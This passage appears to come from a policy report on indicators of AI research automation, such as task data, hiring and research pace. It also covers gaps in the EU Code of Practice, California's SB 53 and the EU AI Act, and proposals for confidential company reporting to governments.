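They consider data on long tasks, the pace of research progress and researchers' impressions especially valuable and fairly easy to collect. Data on the kinds of work people do may be more informative about the bottleneck view. If researchers keep finding new tasks that AI can't do, human work could limit progress for much longer than a fixed list of tasks would suggest.

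Hiring is a weaker sign because staff numbers could stay high or even rise until full automation is close. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that human labour may become more valuable as AI takes over the work around it. Tests of strategy and leadership have a similar problem, since AI may do poorly on them until shortly before it can do everything. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how long AI takes to progress from doing engineering to running experiments and then to coming up with ideas.

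Public rules did little to provide these indicators when Toner and colleagues reviewed them in January 2026. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, both require some openness about advanced AI, but neither focuses on the automation of AI research. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI companies, which matters because most older protections cover only reports of illegal conduct. The EU's AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU.

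Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could give governments detailed figures in private and publish more general ones. In the United States, companies could report voluntarily through the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or the government could require reporting under existing powers such as the Defense Production Act. Chan, Padarath and colleagues favour confidential reports that governments could combine into industry-wide totals, including how companies use their compute and how much of their research spending goes on it.

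Totals across companies would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company's acceleration if progress at the others was slowing. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies already shared useful information informally, and that strict legal duties might lead their lawyers to restrict it. A fixed list of indicators could become outdated as quickly as tests of AI ability have.
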